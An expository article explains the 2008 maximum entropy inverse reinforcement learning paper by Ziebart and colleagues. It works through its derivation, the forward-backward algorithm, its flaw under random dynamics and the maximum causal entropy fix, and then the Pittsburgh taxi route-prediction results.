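# "Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning", the 2008 paper by Ziebart, Maas, Bagnell and Dey

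## Why behaviour does not reveal a single reward, and how maximum entropy chooses

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt IRL) is a method for inferring what an agent values from a record of what it does. Brian Ziebart, Andrew Maas, J. Andrew Bagnell and Anind Dey of Carnegie Mellon University introduced it in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a six-page paper for the 2008 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They wanted a model of drivers' route choices that was good enough to recommend a route or guess a destination from the first part of a trip, and they had location records from Pittsburgh taxis to fit it to. A one-page workshop abstract by Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, with the same title, had sketched the approach in 2007.

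Any such model faces an old difficulty, which is that different preferences can lead to the same behaviour. A driver who takes the motorway may value speed, dislike junctions, or have no preference and have chosen it by chance, and the record of the trip looks the same in each case. Ziebart and his co-authors found a principled way to make predictions despite this difficulty, though they did not remove it.

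### Paths, features and rewards

The Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of sequential choice. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each possible next state, and a reward for being in a state. On a road map, the states are stretches of road and the actions are the ways of leaving a junction. The outcomes are certain because a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. MDPs with random outcomes need additional mathematics. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A path, or trajectory, is one complete sequence of states and actions from start to end.

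Reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and searches for a policy that collects as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), extracts a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. One reason to do this is that people can often perform a task without being able to write down what makes a performance good. Abbeel and Ng gave driving as their example in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). A driver trades speed against following distance, lane position and the safety of pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but they doubted that they could put exact numbers on those trade-offs.

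To make the search manageable, they assumed that reward is linear in a list of measured properties, the features, and Ziebart's group did the same. Adding up the features along a path gives its feature counts, written f: so many miles of motorway, so many left turns. Each feature has a weight, and the list of reward weights is θ. The reward of a path is then

θᵀf = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + … + θₖfₖ

The modeller chooses the features and infers their weights from the demonstrated paths. A negative weight on left turns means that each left turn lowers a route's reward. The method summarises the data in a single list of numbers, f̃, the average feature counts over all the demonstrated paths.

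### Two kinds of ambiguity

The demonstrated behaviour is always optimal under many different sets of weights θ, so looking for weights that make it optimal does not identify a single reward. If every weight is zero, all paths have the same reward, so whatever the driver did was optimal. Multiplying a set of weights by any positive number also leaves the best route unchanged. More data does not solve this problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch observe in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that the reward remains undetermined even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

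Abbeel and Ng's response was to stop insisting on the true reward. They asked only that the learner's expected feature counts equal the expert's, a condition that later work calls feature matching. The justification takes one line. Let μ be the learner's expected feature counts and μ_E the expert's. For any weights w whatever,

w·μ − w·μ_E = w·(μ − μ_E) = 0 whenever μ = μ_E

So the learner earns the same expected reward as the expert, even if nobody knows what the reward is. If their feature counts are within a distance ε of each other, and the absolute values of the weights sum to no more than 1, their expected rewards differ by at most ε. Abbeel and Ng showed that if the true reward is not quite linear in the features, the loss is at most proportional to the largest error in the linear approximation. But a learner that matches a poor driver's feature counts will, on average, drive as poorly.

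Feature matching is also ambiguous, because different mixtures of routes can have the same average features. Suppose three routes lead from A to B, with no turns, one turn and two turns, and the number of turns is the only feature. If the demonstrated trips average 0.5 turns, no single route matches, but several mixtures do. One mixture takes the no-turn route half the time and the one-turn route half the time. Another takes the no-turn route three-quarters of the time and the two-turn route the rest. More generally, the routes can have probabilities (0.5 + t, 0.5 − 2t, t) for any t between 0 and 0.25.

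Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reaches one of these more or less by chance, depending on where it starts. It begins with an arbitrary policy, finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the list, and repeats until the margin is close to zero. At the end, a person can pick a policy from the list, or the learner can mix the policies by drawing one at random at the start of each trip. If the algorithm starts from the two-turn route in the example, the matching mixture is (0.75, 0, 0.25). If it starts from the one-turn route, the mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the data give no reason to prefer one mixture over the other. Ziebart and colleagues objected more generally that many policies, and many mixtures of policies, lead to the same feature counts, and that nobody had offered a way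 to decide among them.

### The margin approach

*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) looks for reward weights under which the demonstrated path beats every alternative by a margin that grows with the difference between the two paths. A route that shares most of its length with the demonstration therefore need only score slightly worse. A simple measure of difference is the number of places the planner visits that the teacher did not. The margin rules out the all-zero solution, because a reward of zero everywhere gives every path the same score.

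The method works well when some set of weights makes the demonstrations clearly best, but it has trouble when none does. In the three-route example, a negative weight on turns makes the no-turn route best, a positive weight makes the two-turn route best, and a weight of zero makes all three equal. No weight makes the one-turn route the single best choice, yet real drivers may well take it. According to Ziebart and colleagues, such cases arise often, because people behave imperfectly or the features leave out something that mattered to them.

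Maximum margin planning can still work when the expert is imperfect, because it includes slack variables, which permit violations of the margin at a penalty. In their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) count this as its advantage over Abbeel and Ng's method, which can return weights of zero when the expert is imperfect, whereas slack allows informative weights to survive. They are right about this advantage, but the output is still a planner that produces one best route. It cannot represent drivers taking the direct road most of the time and another route on other days, and it cannot give the probability of a trip.

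Ratliff and colleagues also objected to feature matching. A policy that matches an expert's feature counts is near-optimal for every reward linear in the features at once, and they thought it a strong assumption that this was possible. They preferred to copy the expert's behaviour and remain agnostic about whether any real reward lay behind it. The disagreement is partly about purpose. A single good route is enough for a robot that must cross a field, but not for predicting what a city's taxi drivers will do.

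### Jaynes's principle

The tool that Ziebart's group brought to the problem came from statistical physics. In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that when the evidence is compatible with many probability distributions, one should adopt the one with the greatest entropy. The entropy of a distribution P over paths is

H(P) = −Σ P(path) ln P(path)

where the sum runs over all paths. It is zero when one path is certain and largest when all are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and three equally likely paths have an entropy of about 1.10 nats. Jaynes's reasoning was that any distribution of lower entropy builds in some commitment that the evidence does not supply.

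For paths, the evidence is the list of average feature counts. Of all the distributions over paths that match these counts, MaxEnt IRL chooses the one with the highest entropy. The comparison for the three routes is as follows.

| | No turns | One turn | Two turns | Average turns | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of the first two routes | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Mixture of the first and third | 0.750 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
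| Maximum entropy | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 | 0.5 | 0.90 |

The mixtures in the first two rows each give one route zero probability, although an average of 0.5 turns is no reason to exclude any route. The maximum entropy distribution gives all three routes some probability, with less for routes that have more turns.

This caution has a drawback, because the method uses only the average. Suppose half the trips behind the 0.5 had no turns and half had one, and that drivers tolerate one turn but strongly dislike two. MaxEnt IRL would still predict that about 12 per cent of trips take the two-turn route. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee does not apply here, because the drivers' reward is not linear in the number of turns. The modeller can address this by adding a feature, such as an indicator for routes with more than one turn, and matching its average too. The quality of the predictions therefore depends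 heavily on the modeller's choice of features.

### Where the exponential comes from

The general solution follows from the method of Lagrange multipliers, a standard way to maximise a quantity under constraints. The constraints are that the expected feature counts equal f̃ and that the probabilities sum to one. Attach a multiplier to each, calling the multipliers for the features θ and the one for the total λ, and form

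−Σ P ln P + θᵀ(Σ P f − f̃) + λ(Σ P − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to the probability of each path must be zero:

−ln P(path) − 1 + θᵀf + λ = 0

Solving for P(path) gives exp(θᵀf) times a constant that is the same for every path. Since the probabilities must add to one, that constant has to be one over the sum of all the exponentials, so

P(path) = exp(θᵀf) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θᵀf)

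The sum Z is called the partition function, a name that also comes from statistical physics. Two paths with equal reward have equal probability, and the probability of a path rises exponentially with its reward. In the example, θ is about −0.83 and exp(−0.83) is about 0.43, so each extra turn multiplies the probability of a route by about 0.43.

The derivation makes no reference to desires or goals. The numbers θ enter it as multipliers, one for each average to be matched, and appear where reward weights would. The linear form of the reward also comes from the constraints. As Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, matching averages of features yields an exponent that is a weighted sum of those features. Reading θᵀf as what the driver wants adds the hypothesis that people choose better routes exponentially more often than worse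 ones, which the mathematics alone cannot establish.

### Fitting the weights

The formula gives the shape of the distribution but not the value of θ. A natural way to find it is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the demonstrated trips as probable as possible. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is

L(θ) = θᵀf̃ − ln Z(θ)

and its gradient, the direction in which L rises fastest, is

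∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(path) f

The gradient of the log-likelihood is the demonstrated feature counts minus the counts that the current weights predict. At the maximum the gradient is zero, so the counts match. Maximum likelihood within the exponential family and maximum entropy under feature matching therefore give the same θ, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still holds.

In the example, the search starts at θ = 0, where the three routes are equally likely and the predicted average is one turn. The demonstrations average 0.5 turns, so the gradient is −0.5 and the weight on turns should fall. A step of that size brings θ to −0.5 and the predicted average to 0.68, leaving a gradient of −0.18. The steps keep shrinking, and θ converges to −0.83. At that value, the average log-probability of a demonstrated trip is −0.90, the negative of the entropy in the table.

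The log-likelihood is concave when outcomes are deterministic, although Ziebart and colleagues called it convex and Osa and colleagues repeat the word. In the one-feature case, its second derivative is minus the variance of the feature count, which is never positive. The sign error has no practical consequence, because maximising a concave function is the same task as minimising its negative, which is convex. Either way, a search cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is not also global.

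If no demonstrated trip contained a turn, the gradient would never reach zero and the weight on turns would fall towards minus infinity. The averages also contain error because they come from a finite sample of trips, but according to the 2008 paper, the bound on this error grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Miroslav Dudík and Robert Schapire showed, in work the paper cites, that allowing for this error is equivalent to adding a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The penalty also keeps the weights finite.

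### What is unique, and what is not

The maximum entropy distribution over paths is unique. Suppose two different distributions both matched the feature counts and tied for the highest entropy. Their average would also match the counts, and because entropy is strictly concave, it would have higher entropy than either, so neither could have been the highest. Ziebart and colleagues had already called the trajectory distribution "unique" in the 2007 abstract, and acknowledged that the exact reward might be unrecoverable from the data.

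The exponential model removes part of the ambiguity about rewards. The all-zero reward, which was compatible with any behaviour before, now predicts an average of one turn, while the observed average is 0.5. The scale of the weights now matters too. Doubling θ to −1.67 would still make the no-turn route the best, but would cut the predicted average to 0.21 turns. However, the scale reflects both how much a driver dislikes turns and how carefully they choose, so a driver who hates turns but chooses carelessly can produce the same −0.83 as one who mildly dislikes them but chooses carefully.

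The weights themselves are unique only if no combination of the features is constant across all the available paths. Suppose each of the three routes crosses two junctions, and a second feature counts the junctions where the driver goes straight on. Turns and straight-ons then sum to two on every route. A weight of −0.83 on turns and zero on straight-ons gives the same distribution as zero on turns and +0.83 on straight-ons, and so does any split between them. We therefore can't distinguish a dislike of turning from a liking for going straight, however many trips we observe over these routes. The difference could be large on another map, because a positive weight on straight-ons makes a longer route more attractive if the driver goes straight on at the extra junctions, whereas a dislike of turns does not.

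MaxEnt IRL chooses a distribution over trajectories, but descriptions of the method often blur this point. Gammelli and colleagues write that it seeks a distribution over reward functions, although every equation in their derivation concerns a distribution over trajectories. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same mistake when they introduce entropy methods, but a paragraph later they correctly say that Ziebart's method recovers a distribution over all trajectories. Osa and colleagues make a different mistake when they present the maximum entropy principle as a way to obtain "the unique reward function". *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) correctly defines the method as a choice among trajectory distributions with matching features.

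In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir published a method that does produce a distribution over rewards. It uses Bayes' theorem to combine prior beliefs about the reward with the evidence of the expert's actions. For the three routes, it would give the probability that the weight on turns lies between, say, −1 and −0.6. MaxEnt IRL assigns probabilities only to the routes. It estimates the weight as −0.83 and doesn't indicate how uncertain that estimate is.

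## Computing the fit, and what goes wrong when outcomes are random

Each step in the search for θ requires the average feature counts that the current weights predict. With three routes, that average takes three lines of arithmetic, but a road network has far too many routes to list. If every road segment leads on to three others, there are about 3.5 billion paths of twenty segments, and each further segment triples the number. Algorithm 1 in the 2008 paper avoids listing the paths.

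The procedure works because the features belong to states, so the predicted average depends only on the expected number of visits to each state. Writing D for the expected visits to a state and f for that state's features, the gradient becomes

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ D f

where the sum now runs over states, of which there are far fewer than paths. The remaining task is to find D.

### Algorithm 1 by hand

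In an example network with four states, a driver starts on road A and wants to reach the goal G. Road A leads to B or C, B leads to G or C, and C leads only to G. Roads A and B are one mile long, C is two miles long, and G has no length. Miles are the only feature, and their current weight is minus the natural logarithm of 2, or about −0.69, so each mile halves a path's exponentiated reward.

The backward pass starts at the goal and computes, for each state, the sum Z of the exponentiated rewards of all paths from there to the goal. At the goal itself Z is 1. The Z of an action is the exponentiated reward of the current state times the Z of the state it leads to, and the Z of a state is the sum over its actions:

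Z(C) = ¼ × 1 = 1/4

Z(B) = ½ × 1 + ½ × ¼ = 5/8

Z(A) = ½ × 5/8 + ½ × ¼ = 7/16

Listing the paths gives the same answer. The three routes from A are two, three and four miles long, and 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 7/16.

The probability of an action is its Z divided by the Z of the state. At A, the driver turns into B with probability 5/7 and into C with probability 2/7. At B, the driver goes straight to the goal with probability 4/5 and takes C with probability 1/5. The route A–B–G therefore has probability 5/7 × 4/5 = 4/7, which equals its share of Z, (1/4)/(7/16). Choosing at each junction with these probabilities produces the maximum entropy distribution over whole paths.

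The forward pass starts with one driver on A and uses the probabilities of each turn to compute the expected visits to the other roads. Road B receives 5/7 of a visit. Road C receives 2/7 directly and 1/7 by way of B, for a total of 3/7. In a network with loops, a driver can return to the same road, so the algorithm keeps a separate count for each time step and adds up the counts. The predicted distance is 1 + 5/7 + 2 × 3/7, or about 2.57 miles. If the demonstrated trips average 2.4 miles, the gradient is 2.4 − 2.57, or −0.17, and the weight on miles should become more negative.

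The 2008 paper prints the forward step with its indices swapped. As printed, the formula would move drivers onto road B from C and G, the places B leads to, and none from A. The surrounding text makes the intention clear, but anyone who codes the printed formula will get wrong answers even on a map this small.

Each sweep of the algorithm handles every transition once, so the amount of computation grows with the size of the map times the number of sweeps, not with the number of paths. When paths have no maximum length, the algorithm uses a large fixed number of steps as an approximation.

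### Relatives of the algorithm, and when Z is finite

Ziebart and colleagues compared the procedure to two established ones. Conditional random fields are statistical models that label a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, and assign probabilities to whole labellings at once. Their standard forward-backward algorithm has the same two passes. The other relative is value iteration, which finds the best policy for a known reward by repeatedly updating the value of each state from the values of its neighbours. Taking logarithms in the backward pass shows the connection. With V = ln Z,

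V(state) = θᵀf + ln Σ exp V(next state)

Replacing the logarithm of the sum with the largest V(next state) turns this into value iteration. In the example, the best route from A has a reward of −1.39, while ln Z(A) is higher, at −0.83, because the two longer routes also add to Z.

Z is always finite if paths have a maximum length or if future rewards are discounted by a constant factor at each step. Otherwise, it can be infinite even if every reward is negative. Suppose each junction offers two roads that carry on and one that leads to the goal, and each step has a reward of −0.5. Adding a step doubles the number of unfinished paths but multiplies the exponentiated reward of each by only 0.61, so the paths of each length together add more to Z than those one step shorter. In this example, Z converges only if the reward per step is below −0.69. According to the 2008 paper, Z must converge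 at the entropy-maximising weights whenever the demonstrated paths all end after finitely many steps.

### Adding chance

On a road map, the action determines the next state. A robot's wheels may slip, however, and a path then depends on luck as well as choice. The 2008 paper extends the model to such cases by imagining that chance settles everything in advance. Picture a card that lists where each action in each state would lead. Given the card, the MDP is deterministic and the exponential formula applies. Averaging over all possible cards gives the paper's Equation 3:

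P(path) = Σ P(card) exp(θᵀf) / Z(θ, card)

where the sum includes only the cards that are compatible with the path. Twenty actions with two possible outcomes each already produce more than a million cards, and every card has its own Z, so the exact calculation is usually intractable. The authors therefore assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that Z is the same for every card. This gives Equation 4:

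P(path) ≈ exp(θᵀf) / Z(θ) × the product of the transition probabilities along the path

Algorithm 1 uses this version. Its backward pass weights each next state by the probability of reaching it.

A single choice is enough to make the approximation fail. A safe action yields a reward of 0. A risky action yields +4 with probability 0.1 and −4 otherwise, an average of −3.2. Under Equation 4 the weights of the three possible paths are

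safe: 1

risky and lucky: 0.1 × exp(4) = 5.46

risky and unlucky: 0.9 × exp(−4) = 0.016

The lucky outcome dominates the sum, so the risky action gets about 85 per cent of the probability. The approximation's assumption is badly wrong here, since Z is 55.6 on the lucky card and 1.02 on the unlucky one.

| | Safe | Risky and lucky | Risky and unlucky | Risky in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation 3 | 88.6% | 9.8% | 1.6% | 11.4% |
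| Equation 4 | 15.4% | 84.3% | 0.3% | 84.6% |
| Maximum causal entropy | 96.1% | 0.4% | 3.5% | 3.9% |

No policy can produce the distribution over paths in Equation 4. Even an agent that always takes the risk is lucky only one time in ten, yet the "risky and lucky" path has a probability of 84 per cent. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain that moving the transition probabilities inside the exponential adds their logarithms to the reward, as if the agent could get the outcome it wanted by accepting a lower reward. Here it would give up 2.30 to get a reward of 4, a net gain of 1.70. Sergey Levine, in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), similarly attributes the problem to assuming that the agent controls the dynamics as well as its actions, with a penalty for departing from the true dynamics.

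Computing Equation 3 exactly would reduce the error in this example but wouldn't remove its cause, which is that the equation describes an agent that chooses after reading the card. Under the equation, the agent takes the risky action 11.4 per cent of the time and succeeds in 86 per cent of those cases. An agent that doesn't know the outcome in advance needs a different model.

### Maximum causal entropy

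Ziebart and colleagues eventually supplied that model themselves, after a flawed first attempt in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (Ziebart, Maas et al., 2009). That paper called the earlier treatment approximate and offered an exact one, which maximises the entropy of the path distribution relative to the environment's own randomness. This principle leads back to Equation 4 unless the path distribution must also respect the true transition probabilities. The recursion printed in the paper differs from Equation 4 and is close to the eventual solution, but it has Z where ln Z should be, so it does not reduce to the 2008 formula when outcomes are certain.

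The repair came a year later from Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. They pointed out that conditional random fields assume knowledge of the whole sequence of states, including states that an agent has yet to reach. Causal entropy conditions each action only on what the agent has seen by then:

H = Σ H(action at t | states up to t, actions before t)

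where the sum runs over the time steps t. The method maximises this quantity subject to feature matching, with the transition probabilities held at their true values.

Ordinary entropy over whole paths is unsuitable here because, as Gleave and Toyer show, it equals causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions. Maximising it therefore rewards an action merely for having an unpredictable result. Suppose one action always leads to the same state, another leads to either of two states with equal probability, and the three possible paths have identical features. Ordinary entropy is highest when the three paths are equally likely, which requires the agent to take the unpredictable action two-thirds of the time. Causal entropy is highest when the agent takes each action half the time.

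The solution is a pair of equations, usually called the soft Bellman equations after the equations behind value iteration:

Q(state, action) = Σ P(next state | state, action) V(next state)

V(state) = θᵀf + ln Σ exp Q(state, action)

The probability of an action is proportional to exp Q. The first equation takes a plain average over outcomes, whereas Equation 4 exponentiates, averages and takes the logarithm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes risk-seeking policies in this family of models to this second calculation. For the risky action, the plain average is −3.2 and Equation 4 gives +1.70. Under the soft Bellman equations, the action's probability is therefore exp(−3.2)/(1 + exp(−3.2)), or about 4 per cent. When each action has only one possible outcome, the two calculations agree and the 2010 model reduces to the 2008 one, so the correction does not affect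 the predictions for drivers on a road map.

Maximum causal entropy also has a guarantee that Equation 4 lacks. Of all the ways to predict actions from what the agent has seen so far, it has the smallest worst-case logarithmic loss over all behaviours with the observed feature counts. A test on a simulated helicopter used five flights, made by adding noise to the actions of an optimal hovering controller. Maximum margin planning did poorly because no cost function had an optimal flight that matched the demonstrations. The controller that was optimal under the costs learned by maximum causal entropy did at least as well as the noisy flights on the true cost, and often better. The guarantee that it will do at least as well requires a quadratic cost, which the simulation had.

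### Does the printed algorithm fit the printed model?

The 2010 paper replaced Equation 4 but did not establish whether Algorithm 1 had fitted that equation correctly. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020, revised 2021), Snoswell, Singh and Ye reviewed the existing algorithms and implementations and found that these compute the expected feature counts only approximately.

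The error in Algorithm 1 comes from a mismatch between its two passes. The backward pass follows Equation 4, which favours lucky outcomes as well as the actions that can lead to them. The forward pass uses the resulting action probabilities but moves the agent according to the true dynamics. In the example, 85 per cent of agents take the risky action and only a tenth of those are lucky, so the predicted average reward is −2.71. The average under Equation 4 is +3.36, so the gradient compares the demonstrations with the wrong average.

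This can make the fit fail completely. Suppose the reward is a payoff with a weight of 1, and the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy policy, taking the risk about 4 per cent of the time for an average payoff of −0.13. Equation 4 gives the risky action a probability of at least 37.5 per cent at any weight, so the printed algorithm never predicts an average payoff above −1.2. The gradient is therefore positive at every weight, and the weight rises without limit.

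An exact algorithm for Equation 4 does reach a solution on the same data, but it gives a weight of about 0.25 and predicts that the agent takes the risk 38 per cent of the time. This solution matches the average payoff by overestimating both how often the agent takes the risk and how often the risk pays off. Maximum causal entropy recovers the weight of 1, but only because the demonstrator in this example behaves as that model assumes.

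Snoswell and colleagues gave such an exact algorithm. It applies the reweighting of random outcomes in the forward pass as well, and pads short paths so that all have the same length. They also gave a better derivation of Equation 4, one that does not assume randomness hardly matters. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution P is from another, Q, as the average under P of ln(P/Q). Minimising the divergence from the environment's own path probabilities, subject to feature matching, yields exactly the form of Equation 4. This derivation makes the model coherent, but an agent that cannot control chance may still be unable to produce the resulting distribution.

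### Finite data under random dynamics

Even with the right model and exact computation, random outcomes in the sample of demonstrations can distort the fit. The previous section's equivalence between feature matching and maximum likelihood depends on deterministic outcomes. Suppose 250 demonstrations include ten risky choices, and two of them turn out lucky when one would be typical. The average payoff is then −0.096. Matching it under maximum causal entropy gives a weight of 1.09, as if the agent had taken only 7.5 risks. Maximum likelihood gives a weight of 0.99, because it is fitted to the choices themselves and the agent took the risk 4 per cent of the time.

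Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out this relationship in general. They studied entropy-regularised min-max IRL, the formulation behind maximum causal entropy. It searches for the reward under which the demonstrations fall least short of the best achievable total of reward and entropy bonus. For any reward, its loss differs from the likelihood loss by a sum of terms of the form

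V(next state) − average V(next state)

Each term measures how lucky one transition was. With deterministic dynamics, every term is zero, and the two methods give the same answer on any data set. With random dynamics, the terms average to zero only in the long run, so the methods agree given unlimited data but can differ on a finite sample.

The min-max loss is convex for linear rewards, but the luck terms make the likelihood loss generally nonconvex when outcomes are random. In a footnote to the 2008 paper, Ziebart et al. proposed removing the variation due to chance from the observed feature counts to make better use of limited data, and warned that the resulting likelihood was not convex either.

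For the min-max method, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated paths. Their error measure gives little importance to weight changes that barely affect behaviour. The excess KL divergence between the demonstrator's path distribution and the fitted one shrinks at the same rate. Earlier guarantees for the quality of the fit had a 1/√n rate, under which halving the error requires four times as many demonstrations, compared with twice as many under a 1/n rate.

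The result applies to paths of limited length, independent demonstrations, and rewards that are linear in bounded features, with a known limit on the size of the weights. It also requires a minimum number of demonstrations, and every change in the weights must change the distribution over paths. The earlier example violates this last condition because it pairs turns with straight-ons, but the analysis can still use the combinations of weights that do affect behaviour. The demonstrator does not have to visit every state or follow the model exactly. But if the model is wrong, the estimate converges to the weights that fit best within that model, which may not reflect what the demonstrator values.

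When the dynamics are deterministic and the model is correct, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. With random dynamics, likelihood fitting might give more accurate estimates from the same data, but it is hard to compute because the problem is nonconvex. No one knows whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and computationally tractable in that case, even for problems small enough to write out as a table.

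## Predicting the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers

Road maps have no random outcomes, so the experiment in the 2008 paper avoided the worst of these problems. Ziebart and colleagues collected location records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving in and around Pittsburgh. The position readings were sparse, so the team worked out which roads each taxi had taken using a particle filter, which tracks many guesses about a vehicle's position at once. Splitting the records wherever a taxi had stopped gave about 13,000 trips. The team discarded roughly 30 per cent of them as too noisy, too circular or too short (fewer than ten road segments). It learned the weights from 20 per cent of the rest, only about 1,850 trips, and kept the other 7,403 for testing.

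### One set of weights for all destinations

The paper models the road network as a deterministic MDP with more than 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 transitions at junctions. A trip's destination is a state where costs stop accumulating, so each destination produces a slightly different MDP. The paper assumes that drivers weigh roads and turns the same way wherever they are going, so its model can learn a single set of weights from all the trips. A model that learns turn probabilities directly needs a separate set for every destination, and most destinations have very few trips to learn from.

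A route has 22 feature counts, including the miles driven on each type of road, at each level of speed and on roads with each number of lanes, and the numbers of straight-ons, lefts, rights, hard lefts and hard rights. To make the learned costs readable, the team converted them to seconds by fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour, or about 55 seconds a mile. The team also learned a fixed cost of 1.4 seconds per road segment, which penalises routes made up of many short roads.

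These costs are ambiguous in the same way as the weights on turns and straight-ons in the earlier example. Each mile counts once under road type, once under speed and once under number of lanes, so the cost in seconds of a mile of local road depends partly on how the fitting procedure happened to divide the mile's total cost among the three.

The team fitted the model by maximising the probability of each trip within a fixed class of reasonably good paths, rather than among all possible routes. This was faster and limited the number of loops. The results below are therefore not a direct test of Algorithm 1 as printed.

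### The action-based model and label bias

One of the models that MaxEnt IRL had to beat came from Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method. In this action-based model, the probability of an action depends on the value of the best route after it:

P(action | state) ∝ exp Q*(state, action)

On a road map, Q* for an action is minus the cost of the lowest-cost route to the destination that starts with that action. The driver may make a mistake at this junction, but the model calculates the value of each option as if the rest of the drive will be perfect. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore describes the randomness in the Bayesian method as optimisation error.

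Ziebart and colleagues illustrated the difference with three equally good routes from A to B. Routes 1 and 2 start on the same road and split later, while route 3 is separate from the beginning. MaxEnt IRL gives each route a probability of one third. In the action-based model, a driver at A chooses between two equally good roads, each with a probability of 50 per cent. Routes 1 and 2 share the probability of their common road, so they get 25 per cent each, while route 3 gets 50 per cent. The action-based probabilities also depend on the direction of travel. If the three routes reach B on separate roads, a driver going back to A chooses among all three at once, and each gets a third.

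Researchers who work on conditional random fields call this effect label bias. The action-based model divides probability between routes only at the junction where they separate, so a route through an area with many junctions tends to lose probability at each one. The route with the highest reward may not be the most probable. If routes 1 and 2 have a reward of −1 and route 3 has −1.5, the action-based model gives route 3 about 38 per cent and the two better routes 31 per cent each. MaxEnt IRL gives the better routes 38 per cent each and route 3 23 per cent.

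### Are overlapping routes separate alternatives?

Transport researchers have long worried about the opposite mistake, which is treating overlapping routes as fully separate choices. If routes 1 and 2 share nine-tenths of their length and differ only in which side of the last block they use, a driver probably thinks of them as one route. Without route 2, MaxEnt IRL splits the traffic equally between routes 1 and 3. Adding route 2 raises the share of traffic on the road that routes 1 and 2 have in common from a half to two-thirds, although drivers gain almost nothing from the extra route. The action-based model leaves that share at a half.

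Zhao and Liang (2022), in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, name path size logit as a widely used correction for overlap. In its simplest version, a stretch of road counts in full towards a route's size if no other route uses it, and by half if two routes share it. Multiplying each route's exponentiated reward by its size then lowers the probability of overlapping routes. If routes 1 and 2 share 80 per cent of their length, each has a size of 0.6, and the probabilities of routes 1, 2 and 3 become 27, 27 and 45 per cent. With no overlap, the formula gives the same probabilities as MaxEnt IRL, and with nearly complete overlap it approaches the action-based figures. But this second match is a coincidence, since the action-based probabilities depend on where the routes split and not on how much road they share.

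The objection also applies to a model from the transport literature itself. In 2013 Mogens Fosgerau, Emma Frejinger and Anders Karlström published recursive logit, which treats a route as a series of choices between roads. At each junction, every option has a value that the researcher can model and a random part that only the traveller knows. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, explain why the result matches MaxEnt IRL on a deterministic network without discounting. With V = ln Z, as before, the probability of the next road is

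P(next road) = exp(reward of current road + V(next road) − V(current road))

Multiplying these probabilities along a route cancels every V except those at the two ends, leaving exp(total reward)/Z, the formula from the 2008 paper. The underlying computation is older than either model. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (Zimmermann and Frejinger, 2019) traces the idea of avoiding a list of routes to a traffic model that Dial published in 1971.

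The two traditions nevertheless interpret the formula differently. For an economist, the randomness represents what the traveller knows and the researcher doesn't, whereas under Jaynes's principle it comes from assuming no more than the data show. Overlap between routes is a problem under either interpretation. The size of a route depends on which other routes exist, so it can't be a feature of a single road segment, and Algorithm 1 can't use it. According to Tran and colleagues, later versions of recursive logit let the amount of randomness vary from road to road, which allows similar routes to be closer substitutes. Another family of models instead predicts traffic flow on each road. These models handle shared roads naturally, but many combinations of routes can produce the same flows.

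### The results

Ziebart and colleagues tested how well each model predicted a driver's route from the start and end of the trip. They compared MaxEnt IRL with the action-based model, maximum margin planning and a simple rule that picks the fastest route based on road speeds.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | n/a |
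| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | n/a |
| Action-based, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | n/a |
| MaxEnt IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

MaxEnt IRL scored best on every measure, and the team reports that its advantage was statistically significant at the 1 per cent level, but the gains in route prediction are small. MaxEnt IRL matched 6.4 percentage points more distance than the fastest-route rule, while the action-based model matched 5.4 points more than that rule. On the stricter measure, the share of trips with at least a 90 per cent match, MaxEnt IRL led the action-based model by 2.2 points, or about 165 of the 7,403 test trips. Its predictions still fell short of a 90 per cent match on almost half of the trips.

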